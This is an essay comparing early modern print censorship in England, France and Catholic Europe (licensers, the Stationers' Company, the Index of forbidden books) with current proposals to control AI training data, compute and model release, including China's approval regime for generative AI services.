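# What early modern print licensing teaches about controlling what AI models are trained on

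## How printing was controlled and how an AI model is trained

Print licensing was a form of censorship under which nobody could lawfully print a text until an official had read and approved it. States and churches in much of Europe relied on it from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, usually alongside lists of forbidden books, caps on the number of printing presses, inspection of foreign books at ports, and guilds whose members alone could print. Each control applied at a chokepoint, a stage that everything must pass through and that few people control, so a rule there reaches everyone downstream. The English government could not watch every reader, but in 1637 it listed by name the twenty master printers it allowed.

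Governments and companies are now considering similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These programs learn from an enormous body of text, images and other data, and can then answer questions, write software and do many other tasks. The worry is that some of what they learn will help people do serious harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Such safeguards apply to finished models. Other proposals would control the text, biological data and computing power used in training, and these most resemble the old controls on print.

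### A book's route to the reader

England's Licensing Act 1662 is a convenient guide to the older system because Parliament tried to control nearly every step of the printing trade. British History Online has the full text, *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*.

Authors supplied the text but had little importance in how printing was controlled. A printer or bookseller normally bought the manuscript. *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (Deazley, 2008) recounts that leading printers told the Privy Council, the monarch's advisers, in 1586 that the first printer of a book commonly paid for the author's work. The author's name mattered mostly to the authorities. Under the 1662 Act, an official could require the printer to declare it, which gave the government one more person to pursue if the book caused trouble.

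The manuscript then went to a licenser, an official or cleric who read it and granted or refused the licence legally required to print it. Once it was licensed, its owner took it to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, to enter the title in the guild's register. A book could be stopped here too, often for commercial reasons. Entry gave a guild member the sole right to print the work, and authors could not hold that right because they were not members, as Deazley explains in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (2008). Other titles were off limits because someone held a printing patent, a royal grant of the sole right to print a title or a class of books. In the 1570s, printing an orthodox catechism could still get a printer into trouble because John Day held the patent for it. Another patent covered music books and ruled paper. The bibliographer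 W. W. Greg, whom Deazley cites, estimated that printers and booksellers entered only 60 to 70 per cent of London-printed books in the register between 1576 and 1640.

Printing needed a press, metal type and trained workers, and the 1662 Act covered all three. Anyone who set up a press, or knowingly let a room to a printer, had to notify the Company. The joiner who built the press, the smith who forged its ironwork and the founder who cast the type also had to notify it or pay a five-pound fine. Each authorised printer gave a £300 bond, with guarantors, promising to print nothing unlicensed. The oddest of Parliament's exceptions was for one man, John Streater, who could go on printing "as if this Act had never beene made".

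The printed sheets went next to a binder and a bookseller. The Act barred haberdashers, ironmongers, chandlers and other shopkeepers from selling books unless they had a recognised place in the trade. It also allowed officers of the Company, and royal messengers with a warrant, to search printing houses, binderies, shops and warehouses at any time, accompanied by a constable. They could demand to see the licence for whatever they found in production, seize unlicensed sheets and take the offenders before a magistrate. Searching the houses of peers, or of people outside the book trade, required a special warrant.

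English licensers had not reviewed books printed abroad, so Parliament required checks on arrival. Importers could land books only at the port of London, unless the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London gave special permission, and had to submit a catalogue of the whole cargo to one of the two. Customs officers could not release the books until a scholar chosen by the bishops and a member of the Stationers' Company had watched the bales being opened. English-language books printed abroad could not be imported at all.

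The controls in the 1662 Act ended at the bookshop, and the Act placed no general duty on people who only read books. Mary I had tried to control readers directly in June 1558, with a proclamation that put people who possessed heretical or seditious books under martial law.

### English control in outline, 1557 to 1695

This machinery took more than a century to assemble, and it broke down more than once. Henry VIII had set the precedent for licensing before print with a proclamation in 1538, according to Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*. The main dates after that are these:

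- 1557: Mary I granted the Stationers' Company a royal charter that reserved printing in England to its members and to holders of royal patents. She gave heretical books as her reason. Deazley doubts that censorship was the main purpose, since the guild had asked for a charter as early as 1542, and since the Protestant Elizabeth I confirmed it in 1559 with its commitment to Catholic doctrine intact.
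- 1586: The Star Chamber, a royal court that also issued regulations, ordered printers to register their presses with the Company. It confined printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge, and told the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London to read all texts first.
- 1637: The Star Chamber issued a longer decree, which made entry in the register compulsory, extended the inspection of imports, and fixed the number of master printers at twenty and of type-founders at four. Anyone who set up a press without permission faced the pillory and a whipping through the City of London, as the text in Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* makes plain. Historians almost all regard this as the height of the Company's power, according to Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*.
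- 1641: Parliament, at odds with Charles I, abolished the Star Chamber in July, and the decree lost the court that enforced it. The first of a new run of newsbooks, forerunners of the newspaper, appeared in November, and competitors followed within weeks, according to an essay from the publisher Gale.
- 1643: Parliament brought licensing back on its own authority on 14 June, along with entry in the register and powers of search. Its stated reason, in British History Online's *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, was that people had set up private presses in such numbers that "no industry could be sufficient to discover" all the offenders.
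- 1662: After the monarchy's return, Parliament rebuilt most of the 1637 system in the Licensing Act. It gave the Act a life of two years and then renewed it.
- 1679 to 1685: The Act lapsed for six years. Charles II tried to cover part of the gap with a proclamation against unlicensed newsbooks in May 1680, and Parliament revived the Act in 1685.
- 1695: The House of Commons refused another renewal, and licensing before print came to an end in England that May, as Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, describes.

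The other main cases are in continental Europe. In Rome, the papacy published its first Index, a list of forbidden books and authors, in 1559, and later assigned a standing committee of cardinals to revise it. Venice, one of the largest printing centres in Europe, ran its own licensing system and bargained with Rome over how far to enforce the papal lists. In France, the crown employed royal censors to read manuscripts and linked permission to print with the granting of commercial privileges.

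### A model's route to the user

A frontier model also passes through a series of stages before it reaches the public, beginning with data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes the data used to train the company's model Claude Opus 5, which included more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images. Some of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from Anthropic's own web crawler, ClaudeBot. Anthropic also used datasets it had licensed from rightsholders or obtained privately, conversations with users who allowed it or sent in feedback, material generated by other AI models, and physical texts it had acquired.

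Outsiders can close off parts of this supply. A website owner can put up a paywall or ask crawlers to stay away, and Anthropic undertakes to respect paywalls and, "where appropriate", crawling instructions. A rightsholder can refuse a licence, and a government can restrict access to a dataset. Checking what a company used is harder. European Union law now requires developers to publish summaries like Anthropic's, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, assessed 39 summaries when enforcement began in August 2026 and counted another 20 as missing. Even a complete summary is coarse compared with the records of the Stationers' Company, whose clerk wrote down individual titles,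 because Anthropic describes what its crawler collected only by categories such as technical documentation, reference sites and "math sites".

Developers then remove duplicates and illegal material from the data. Some also use training-data filtering, which means removing chosen material before training so that the model never learns it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe the usual method. A classifier, which is a small model, scores each piece of text for how likely it is to contain the unwanted subject. The developer picks a cut-off score and removes whole documents or individual tokens that score above it. They argue for filtering before training because later safeguards leave the unwanted ability inside the model, where a determined user can recover it with a cleverly worded request or more training.

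Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are its weights. For a language model, the training software feeds in text, has the network predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is off, repeating this across the whole collection. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which developers either own or rent from computing companies.

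The amount of computing work, or compute, is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips used for training are the nearest thing in AI to the printing press because they are physical, expensive and in relatively few hands. Lawmakers can use them to control training by restricting who may buy them or by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. This control is weaker than it once was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes new ways of spreading training across many sites, which have made some projects less dependent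 on large central facilities.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behavior. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of data, which is much cheaper. They may use worked examples from one field, such as radiology, or reward the model for answers that people rate highly. Outsiders who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, and may train it on material that the original developer left out. Some rivals can copy part of a strong model's ability without its weights. They use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, so access to the strong model's answers can be enough.

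The last stage is release, and the method of release determines how much control remains. If a company offers its model as a service, the weights stay on machines it controls and users send requests over the internet, so the company can monitor or block use, or withdraw the model. The company can instead publish the weights. Anyone can then run or fine-tune this open-weight model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and nobody can recall it.

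A government can do a lot at this stage when a model is a service, as events in June 2026 showed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the company had released one set of weights in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June access to both stopped after the US government issued an export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from a software firm. Anthropic also mentions the suspension in its standing instructions to Claude Opus 5, an extract of which the programmer Simon Willison has published. A directive could not have stopped access to weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

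### The controls in pairs

The two routes give eight pairs, some much closer than others. A cap on presses and a limit on chips are close, since both act on scarce equipment. A licenser and a training-data filter are further apart, because the licenser read one manuscript at a time, while the filter applies a single rule to trillions of tokens that no person will read in full.

| Where the control acts | In print | In AI |
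|---|---|---|
| Before release | Licence to print | Official approval before a model's release |
| Source material | Index of forbidden books | Restricted access to dangerous data, such as some biological data |
| Content | Expurgation: removing or altering passages so that the rest of a book could circulate | Training-data filtering |
| Equipment | Caps on presses, printers and type-founders | Compute thresholds and limits on chip sales |
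| Borders and copies | Port inspection and bans on foreign printing | Limits on foreign models, leaked weights and distillation |
| Ownership | Printing patents and entry in the register | Copyright and paid licences for training data |
| Enforcement | Searches by the Stationers' Company | Monitoring by AI companies and computing providers |
| After release | Prosecution of authors and printers | Legal liability for harm |

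For every pair, we ask whether the authorities could enforce the control, what it damaged besides its target, and who gained from it. A Commons committee raised versions of all three questions in 1695, when it gave its reasons against renewing the Licensing Act. The reasons Deazley lists include that the Act "in no wise answered the end for which it was made", that it restrained trade, and that the Stationers' Company had abused its position and held a monopoly over the classical authors. In AI, a new rule may benefit the companies already in front, because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build and they can absorb the added expense far more easily than a newcomer can.

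## Official permission before release

A licenser could stop a book before it was printed, which lists of forbidden titles and raids on printing houses could not do, but somebody had to read everything first. English governments kept changing their minds about who should do the reading, and China's internet regulator now has a similar problem with AI models.

### How a manuscript got its licence

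Under the Star Chamber decree of 1637, the official who licensed a book depended on its subject. The chief justices licensed books on the common law, the secretaries of state licensed history and politics, and the Earl Marshal, the officer in charge of coats of arms and titles, licensed heraldry. Everything else, which in Rushworth's text includes divinity, medicine, philosophy and poetry, went to the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London. The heads of Oxford and Cambridge could also license books, but only for printing within their universities, and not books on law or politics. The decree let these officials appoint others to do the reading, and in practice a bishop usually passed the job to a chaplain.

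The owner of the manuscript handed over two handwritten copies, including the preface, dedication and tables. The licenser signed both, returned one and kept the other in an official registry so he could check whether the printer had changed anything. His signature certified that the book contained nothing contrary to the Christian faith, to the doctrine or discipline of the Church of England, to the state, or to good life and good manners. The printer had to put this certificate, with the licenser's name, at the front of the book. Licensers could be punished for what they approved. In 1634 the Star Chamber fined the chaplain Thomas Buckner £50 for licensing William Prynne's attack on stage plays.

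Parliament kept nearly all of this in the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*. The Act let the Lord Chancellor license law books as well, and it let licensers insist on a second copy only if the book was in English. The 1637 decree had also required a fresh licence for every reprint, even of a licensed book. In a bigger concession, Parliament dropped that rule, as Deazley notes, and required a new licence only for reprints with additions or amendments.

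In April 1695 the Commons gave eighteen reasons for letting the Act lapse. The ninth was that it set no fee for a licence. Entering a title in the Stationers' register cost four pence, but the licenser could charge what he liked. The *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*, on British History Online, records the members' view that "great Oppression may be, and has been, practised" under cover of the fee. Their fifteenth reason was that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, so its meaning depended on who was in power. Members argued that if the Catholic James II had kept his throne, a licenser would have judged anti-Catholic books by a very different standard.

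### What happened when the licensers lost control

England went without effective print licensing for a time after Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in July 1641. *Incendiary texts* (Hessayon, 2007) estimates that in the 1630s usually 600 to 700 titles a year were published in the British Isles or by English speakers elsewhere. The total reached almost 900 in 1640, more than 2,000 in 1641 and more than 3,500 in 1642, which no other year matched before the eighteenth century. Many of these were short pamphlets about the quarrel between king and Parliament, so the amount of paper printed grew less than the number of titles.

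Parliament disliked unlicensed printing as much as Charles I had. When it brought licensing back in June 1643, it admitted that its earlier orders had "taken little or no effect", according to the text on British History Online. This time it named the licensers, and the same site reproduces the list as *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* (1911). Twelve men, most of them clergy, licensed books on divinity. Four lawyers licensed law books, and the president and four censors of the physicians' college licensed medical books. Two schoolmasters shared philosophy, history and poetry with Sir Nathaniel Brent, who also handled civil and canon law. Almanacs and mathematics went to the reader of Gresham College or to John Booker, an astrologer. The clerk of the Stationers' Company, who already kept the register, licensed small pamphlets and pictures.

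There were about thirty licensers in all. Hessayon puts output in 1644 at under 1,250 titles, so if every title had gone to a licenser, each would have had about 42 to read that year, or less than one a week. At the 1642 rate, each would have had about 117. Neither load looks impossible, especially since many of the texts ran to only a few pages. But Parliament had assigned twelve clergymen to sermons and theology and only one clerk, who also had his ordinary job to do, to small pamphlets, which were causing most of the trouble. If a third of the titles in 1644 were small pamphlets, he would have had more than 400 to read, about eight a week.

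Output fell after 1642, but licensing can explain only part of the drop, since the country was at war and the new licensing order began only halfway through 1643. By 1648 the total was back to about 2,250, with the order still in force. Mendle (1995), in *De facto freedom, de facto authority*, judges the order only partially successful and describes the people who got around it by never taking a manuscript to a licenser. They were undisciplined members of the Stationers' Company, outsiders, street hawkers and young writers, several of whom had dropped out of Cambridge.

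### Milton's case against the licensers

John Milton attacked the 1643 order in *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet he addressed to Parliament in November 1644. He published it without a licence, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. Readers now mostly remember its argument that truth beats falsehood in an open fight, but much of the pamphlet is about administration, and Milton seems to have tried to imagine the licenser's weekly work.

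Milton's first practical objection was that the order covered too little to do any good, because bad ideas and bad morals also spread through songs, dancing, conversation and books already in people's houses. To be consistent, Parliament would have to license all of it, and he reckoned that the lutes, violins and guitars alone would need more than twenty licensers. It would also have to catalogue every harmful book already printed, hold foreign books until somebody had read them, and employ more officials to cut the bad parts out of useful ones. The order was failing even at the narrow task of controlling print, since a freshly printed royalist newsbook was reaching London every week.

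Milton also doubted that Parliament could find good licensers. The job required someone unusually learned and careful, but it consisted of reading, at fixed times, whatever anybody chose to write, much of it badly written and some of it enormous. He thought no one of ability would want to do that for long, and expected Parliament to end up with licensers who were either ignorant and careless or out for money. The Commons' complaint about fees half a century later supports his prediction about money. His prediction about ignorance and carelessness is harder to judge, because Parliament's 1643 list of licensers included some respected scholars.

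Milton also saw that licensing would slow a book down even after it was approved. Good authors keep making corrections during printing, sometimes many times in one book. The printer dared not depart from the approved copy, so the author would have to take each change back to the licenser, find him and wait for him to read it. Either the press would stand idle or the author would give up the changes and publish a worse book.

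Milton still supported some control of the press. He approved of an earlier order that required at least the printer's name to be recorded, and he accepted that the authorities could burn a book that proved harmful and punish the people responsible. He also excluded Catholicism from the tolerance he asked for, arguing that Catholics would suppress every other religion if they could. In 1651 the Stationers' register began to name him as licenser of *Mercurius Politicus*, the republic's official newsbook.

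### Roger L'Estrange and the missing licences

Charles II's government gave much of the work to Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer who was Surveyor of the Press from August 1663 to 1688. Under the terms Deazley quotes, L'Estrange was to license all books and printed pictures except those on law, state affairs, heraldry, divinity, medicine, philosophy, and the arts and sciences, and those belonging to the king's printers. That left him much popular reading, such as ballads, stories and topical pamphlets. He also ran enforcement for the secretaries of state, with the help of officers called messengers of the press. He had won the position with a tract that argued, among other things, that the Stationers could not be trusted to police themselves.

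The introduction to Randy Robertson's *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England* (2009) gives the best account of L'Estrange's results. In July 1664, L'Estrange announced that he and his deputies had recently seized upwards of 31,000 pamphlets from dissenting booksellers. In 1670 he claimed to have suppressed more than 600 different seditious pamphlets since taking office. British printers issued an average of 992 titles a year between 1662 and 1679, or roughly 7,000 in the seven years he was describing. If his claim was accurate and all the pamphlets were new, he had suppressed nearly one title in eleven. L'Estrange had reason to exaggerate to show his usefulness, so Robertson also considers what follows if the true figure was half as large. The share would then be about one in twenty-three, which is still a lot for an office with so few staff.

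Yet many books were published without a licence and without consequence. The historian Michael Treadwell, whom Robertson quotes, found no evidence that the government ever brought charges under the 1662 Act solely because a work was unlicensed. Every case involved material that officials also thought seditious. The lack of a licence was easier to prove than sedition, which depended on what a text meant, so prosecutors used the missing licence against publications they objected to for other reasons. Robertson thinks this selective enforcement was sensible because messengers had more important work than pursuing unlicensed cookery books. But it left many respectable printers technically breaking the law, and officials could choose which of them to pursue.

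Nobody knows how many books were licensed, because the records are incomplete. The clerk of the Stationers' register recorded the licenser's name beside each title, but some booksellers obtained a licence and then skipped registration to save the four pence. The register also did not cover books legally printed in Oxford, Cambridge, York, Edinburgh or Dublin, and in the early 1690s somebody apparently tore out several leaves, perhaps to steal a competitor's rights. For 1676, Robertson counts at least 148 titles that carry genuine licences but do not appear in the register. The law required printers to include the licence in the book, but they did not always do so. A book could therefore be licensed without a record in either place, so any percentage for licensed printing would be a lower limit.

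Historians have had more success counting the books that officials objected to. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie found about 400 suspect items in the official records for 1641 to 1700, or 0.4 per cent of an estimated 100,000 titles, and concluded that fear of the courts had almost no effect on the trade. Robertson searched a wider range of sources and found at least 2,500, about 2.75 per cent of the titles that survive. Part of the gap comes from how each man counted. The *Eikon Basilike*, a book of meditations attributed to the executed Charles I, appears once in the Commons journals, but printers in England produced 38 editions of it in 1649 alone, and Parliament wanted to stop them all. Robertson's figure is better for this reason, but it is still small, and it cannot include books that people never wrote because they expected a refusal.

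### France's unofficial permission

The French crown recruited more readers to handle the volume of manuscripts, and by the 1760s it had more than a hundred royal censors, most of them scholars, clergy or officials with other jobs. The royal office in charge of the book trade sent each manuscript to a censor who knew the subject. He read it, initialled the pages and wrote a judgment, which might comment on the style as well as the doctrine. A book that passed could receive a royal privilege, and the printer included the censor's approval in the book.

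A privilege endorsed a book in the king's name, and a growing number of books were too unorthodox for the crown to endorse. But if it banned them all, Dutch and Swiss printers would produce them and smugglers would bring them in. France would lose the business, and its officials would no longer see the texts in advance.

The French crown could let a book appear without formally approving it by granting a tacit permission. These permissions already existed when Guillaume-Chrétien de Lamoignon de Malesherbes took charge of the book trade in 1750, but he granted them far more freely until he left the post in 1763. A censor read the manuscript as usual, and the office recorded the decision in a separate register. The book was then published without a privilege or the censor's name, and its title page often named Amsterdam or London even though it had been printed in Paris. For riskier books,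 officials might write nothing down and just tell the police to leave the printer alone. Malesherbes defended the practice in memoranda in 1759. Nearly thirty years later, he remarked that anyone who had read only the books with the government's formal approval would be almost a century behind the times.

A scandal in 1758 showed why officials preferred not to put their names to books. Jean-Pierre Tercier, a senior clerk at the foreign ministry who also worked as a censor, approved *De l'esprit*, a work of materialist philosophy by Claude-Adrien Helvétius. Churchmen and the court were outraged, the crown withdrew the privilege, and Tercier lost his ministry post. A tacit permission left no printed approval to embarrass anybody, and it also gave authors and printers very little to rely on if the government changed its mind. The practice kept French printers in work and allowed many more books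 to appear, but it made the published law a poor guide to what a person could print.

### China's approval of AI models

China has the clearest present example of approval before release. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "socialist core values" and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image (Ball and Hackemann, 2026, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*). Before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the service's safety and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although this is officially called a filing, the company cannot lawfully launch the service until the regulator accepts it.

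The company applies through the regulator's provincial office. It submits a safety assessment, its terms of service, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The office checks these documents and can test the model with its own questions. The national regulator then decides, and publishes the names of the services it accepts.

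The national committee for cybersecurity standards set the pass marks in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard that builds on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The 2024 document starts with the training data. A developer must first sample each source, and may not collect from it if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful under a list of 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. After collection, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 per cent must pass. Software then checks at least a tenth of the collection, of which at least 98 per cent must pass.

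The finished model must also pass tests. The developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Two more banks test whether the model refuses the right questions. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. By contrast, no rule penalised English licensers for rejecting a harmless book.

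These are minimum figures, and companies have apparently had to do much more. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report, which predates the current standard, that the regulator expected 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model should refuse. About half of these prompts concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, which affects what Chinese users can learn from a chatbot about their own history.

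An English licence certified that a book contained nothing objectionable, but the Chinese tests cannot certify this of a model or its training data. A developer can pass with 160 bad items in the sample of 4,000 and 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The sample would also probably miss rare material. If one document in every 100,000 contained instructions for growing a dangerous virus, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 included any of them would be about 4 per cent. The software check would do better if the developer had set it to look for such material. Sampling is a reasonable way to measure whether a model usually behaves as the regulator wants, but a poor way to establish that it lacks a particular piece of dangerous knowledge, which is what many Western advocates of licensing care about most.

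### Proposals to license frontier models

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. That July *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by researchers led by Markus Anderljung, discussed licences as one way to enforce safety standards for the most capable models. It treated a licence to release a model separately from a licence to train one. Refusing a licence to train prevents the model from being made, as refusing a licence prevented a book from being printed, while refusing a licence to release leaves a finished model on the developer's computers.

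In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. It would cover general-purpose models on the scale of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and models for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. To keep their licences, companies would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the same two senators introduced in September 2025, was milder on this point. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, data or model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But models would not have to reach a particular score, so officials would get a great deal of information and no formal power to refuse a model that had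 gone through the programme. State legislators in California, New York and Illinois have relied on published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and so ask for disclosure rather than permission.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in 2023 that licensing would become impossible to enforce as training got cheaper, and that it would concentrate the industry in the few companies able to obtain licences. England's experience partly supports the first objection. Licensing worked tolerably well in the 1630s, when a court with frightening powers enforced it, but badly in the 1640s, when there were many illicit presses and the government was fighting a war. A regulator that could identify every large training run would be in a position similar to that of the licensers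 in the 1630s. Whether it could do so depends mostly on controls over computing power.

### Reading a book and testing a model

A licensing office for AI would have far fewer items to review than an English one did. China's regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, about nineteen months after the first approvals, or around 220 a year. English licensers faced nearly a thousand titles a year under L'Estrange. But a model is harder to review, because an evaluator can't learn what it contains by reading it, as a licenser could with a manuscript. Even after asking a model 70,000 questions, an evaluator does not know how it will answer the next one or what a persistent user could get out of it. More staff would help only up to a point, because the science of testing models is unfinished.

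Milton's complaint that licensing burdens authors who keep correcting their work applies with more force to AI. A company may adjust a model's weights, instructions or safeguards every few weeks. It may also sell one set of weights in two forms, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and a regulator would have to decide whether one approval covered both. In England, the rule of 1637 required a new licence for every reprint, while the rule of 1662 required one only for reprints with changes. The second rule is more practical for AI, but a regulator would have to define which changes matter, which is hard because a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a safeguard that took months to build.

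Delay is a drawback of licensing both books and AI models. Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, once the regulator had cleared it. Five months is a long time in a field where several new frontier models can appear within a year. The delay also provides less safety than it did with books. A manuscript in a licenser's office could persuade hardly anyone, but the company that built a model can use it to write software and help with research while awaiting permission, and a thief can steal its weights. China's rules cover only services to the public, not internal use. A release licence would therefore not address any danger that arises before release.

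Discretion is the hardest of these problems to eliminate. The 1662 standard of "offensive" and the current standard of "harms the country's image" are both bad because a government can apply them to whatever it finds inconvenient. A licence limited to a specific danger, such as meaningful help in making a biological weapon, would leave officials less discretion. But someone would still have to decide how much help is meaningful, and developers have struggled to settle that for their own models.

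A narrow licensing rule would also be easier to enforce fairly. If every chatbot and every hobbyist's fine-tuned model needed a licence, most people would ignore the rule, as many English booksellers ignored licensing, and officials could use it to prosecute anyone they disliked for some other reason. A rule that covered only the developers of a few dozen frontier models would avoid most of this, because a regulator could check all of them and would have little excuse for prosecuting one and overlooking the rest.

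## Lists of forbidden books and restricted access to data

Licensers could do nothing about a book already in print, or one that a printer in a Protestant city had published without asking them. From the 1540s Catholic authorities tried to deal with such books by publishing lists of forbidden titles. A group of biologists, lawyers and security researchers now wants to restrict the data from which AI models could learn about dangerous viruses, and it too has to decide what to do about material that is already public.

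### Making an Index

The early lists were local. Charles V put up posters naming forbidden works in the Low Countries from 1521, but *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) treats the University of Paris's list of 1544 as the first formal Index. The university reissued it five times, and by 1556 it contained more than 500 condemnations. The University of Louvain followed in 1546, on Charles's instructions, with a list of books in Latin, Flemish and French. Venice, Milan and the Spanish and Portuguese Inquisitions also published lists before Rome did.

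Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in January 1559. It listed nearly 600 authors, according to Hannah Marcus's *Escaping the Index of Prohibited Books* (2020). Priests read lists like this aloud from the pulpit, and church officials nailed them to cathedral doors and sent them to booksellers. Under the 1559 rules, booksellers had to give the local inquisitor an inventory of their stock, and priests had to refuse absolution to anyone who owned a forbidden book.

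Paul IV's officials divided the entries into three classes: authors whose works were all banned, authors with only certain books banned, and banned books whose authors were anonymous or uncertain. Every Protestant author went into the first class, whatever his subject. This saved the censors a lot of reading, because they could ban all of an author's books by listing his name. It also meant that more than half of the roughly 1,000 writings they condemned contained nothing against religion, according to Becker and colleagues.

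The bans did serious harm to medicine. Forty-seven of the authors on the list had trained or practised as physicians, and nearly all of them were listed for their religion. Among them were Leonhart Fuchs and Conrad Gessner, whose illustrated books on plants were among the best references a doctor could own. Officials also banned books that a Protestant had merely edited, which deprived Italian doctors of the best modern editions of the ancient Greek medical writers. Andrea Pasquale, physician to the Duke of Tuscany, complained that this would not have happened if any physicians or philosophers had been present. The Venetian government told the Inquisition that if it wanted to burn books, it would have to buy them first. Within two months Rome had issued supplementary instructions and begun looking for something short of a total ban on medical books.

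The Council of Trent, the meeting of bishops that organised the Catholic response to Protestantism, took up the list next, and a papal commission finished the new version in 1564. Bridwell Library's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum* gives totals of 610 authors banned outright, 69 with particular works banned, and 297 banned anonymous titles. Nine in ten of the named authors therefore had all their works banned, and Rome gave no reason for any of the entries. Rome held that the list bound every Catholic without a ruler's consent, but not all rulers agreed. Portugal, Bavaria and the Habsburg Netherlands adopted it by edict, while France and most of Germany did not. Spain kept its own lists but adopted the Roman list's general rules.

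In 1572 the papacy made the Congregation of the Index, a committee of cardinals, responsible for updating the list. It shared the work with the Roman Inquisition and the pope's theologian, the Master of the Sacred Palace. The cardinals sent suspect books to expert readers, considered their opinions and issued edicts against individual titles between full editions of the Index. They worked slowly, and their meeting on 22 May 1621 was the first since March.

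### Late bans and free advertising

After the Roman Index of 1564, the next full one appeared in 1590. According to one calculation in Marcus's *Forbidden Knowledge* (2020), the number of medical titles in print grew more than a hundredfold over the sixteenth century, so a list that stood for twenty-six years missed many new books. Edicts against single titles covered some of them, but these too usually came after the book was on sale.

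The cardinals could ban a book quickly if they did not read it first. In 1619 a London printer published a hostile history of the Council of Trent by Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian friar writing under a false name. McMahon and Marcus (2025), in *Beyond Sarpi*, found the minutes of the meeting that condemned it. One cardinal proposed a ban because of the title, the dedication to the Protestant king of England and the suspicious route by which the text had reached the press. His colleagues agreed, although they did not yet have a printed copy. Latin and English translations still appeared soon after the Italian original.

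Two years later the cardinals banned a set of cross-references to the Council's decrees, which the Portuguese legal scholar Agostinho Barbosa had published in 1618 and the Portuguese Inquisition had approved. The papacy had forbidden anyone to publish commentary on the decrees, and the cardinals had to decide whether pointing readers towards other people's commentary counted. They admitted that the book did not, strictly speaking, interpret anything, but ruled that it was "implicit interpretation". By the time of the ban, a printer in Cologne had combined Barbosa's work with several other commentaries and was selling them as a single volume.

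The Church had to publish the list so that Catholics would know what to avoid, which meant that Protestants could read it too. In 1586 Jean Mareschal, a printer in exile in Heidelberg, pirated an Antwerp handbook of the passages that Catholics were to cut from their books. He sold it to Protestants, who could use it to find the passages the censors objected to. According to Lardner, in *'… through these words comes opinions into the world'*, he left out the place of printing to suggest that the book came from Lyon.

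In 1627 Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, published *Index generalis librorum prohibitorum à pontificiis*, an alphabetical catalogue of books that Catholics had banned or meant to cut passages from. He stated on the title page that it was for the use of the Bodleian and its curators. Historians usually describe it as a buying guide, on the principle that a Protestant library should own the books Rome wanted to destroy. There is no mention of purchases on the title page, but it is hard to see why else the curators would have needed the catalogue. Lardner suspects something similar of the Church of Ireland archbishops who built up the Bolton Library, and wonders how many banned books survive because collectors like them took an interest.

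This advertising probably did not cancel out the ban in Catholic countries, because Becker and colleagues find that printers there issued fewer books by an author once he was on a list. In Oxford and Heidelberg, the Church could not punish anybody, so the ban only publicized the books.

### Licences to read

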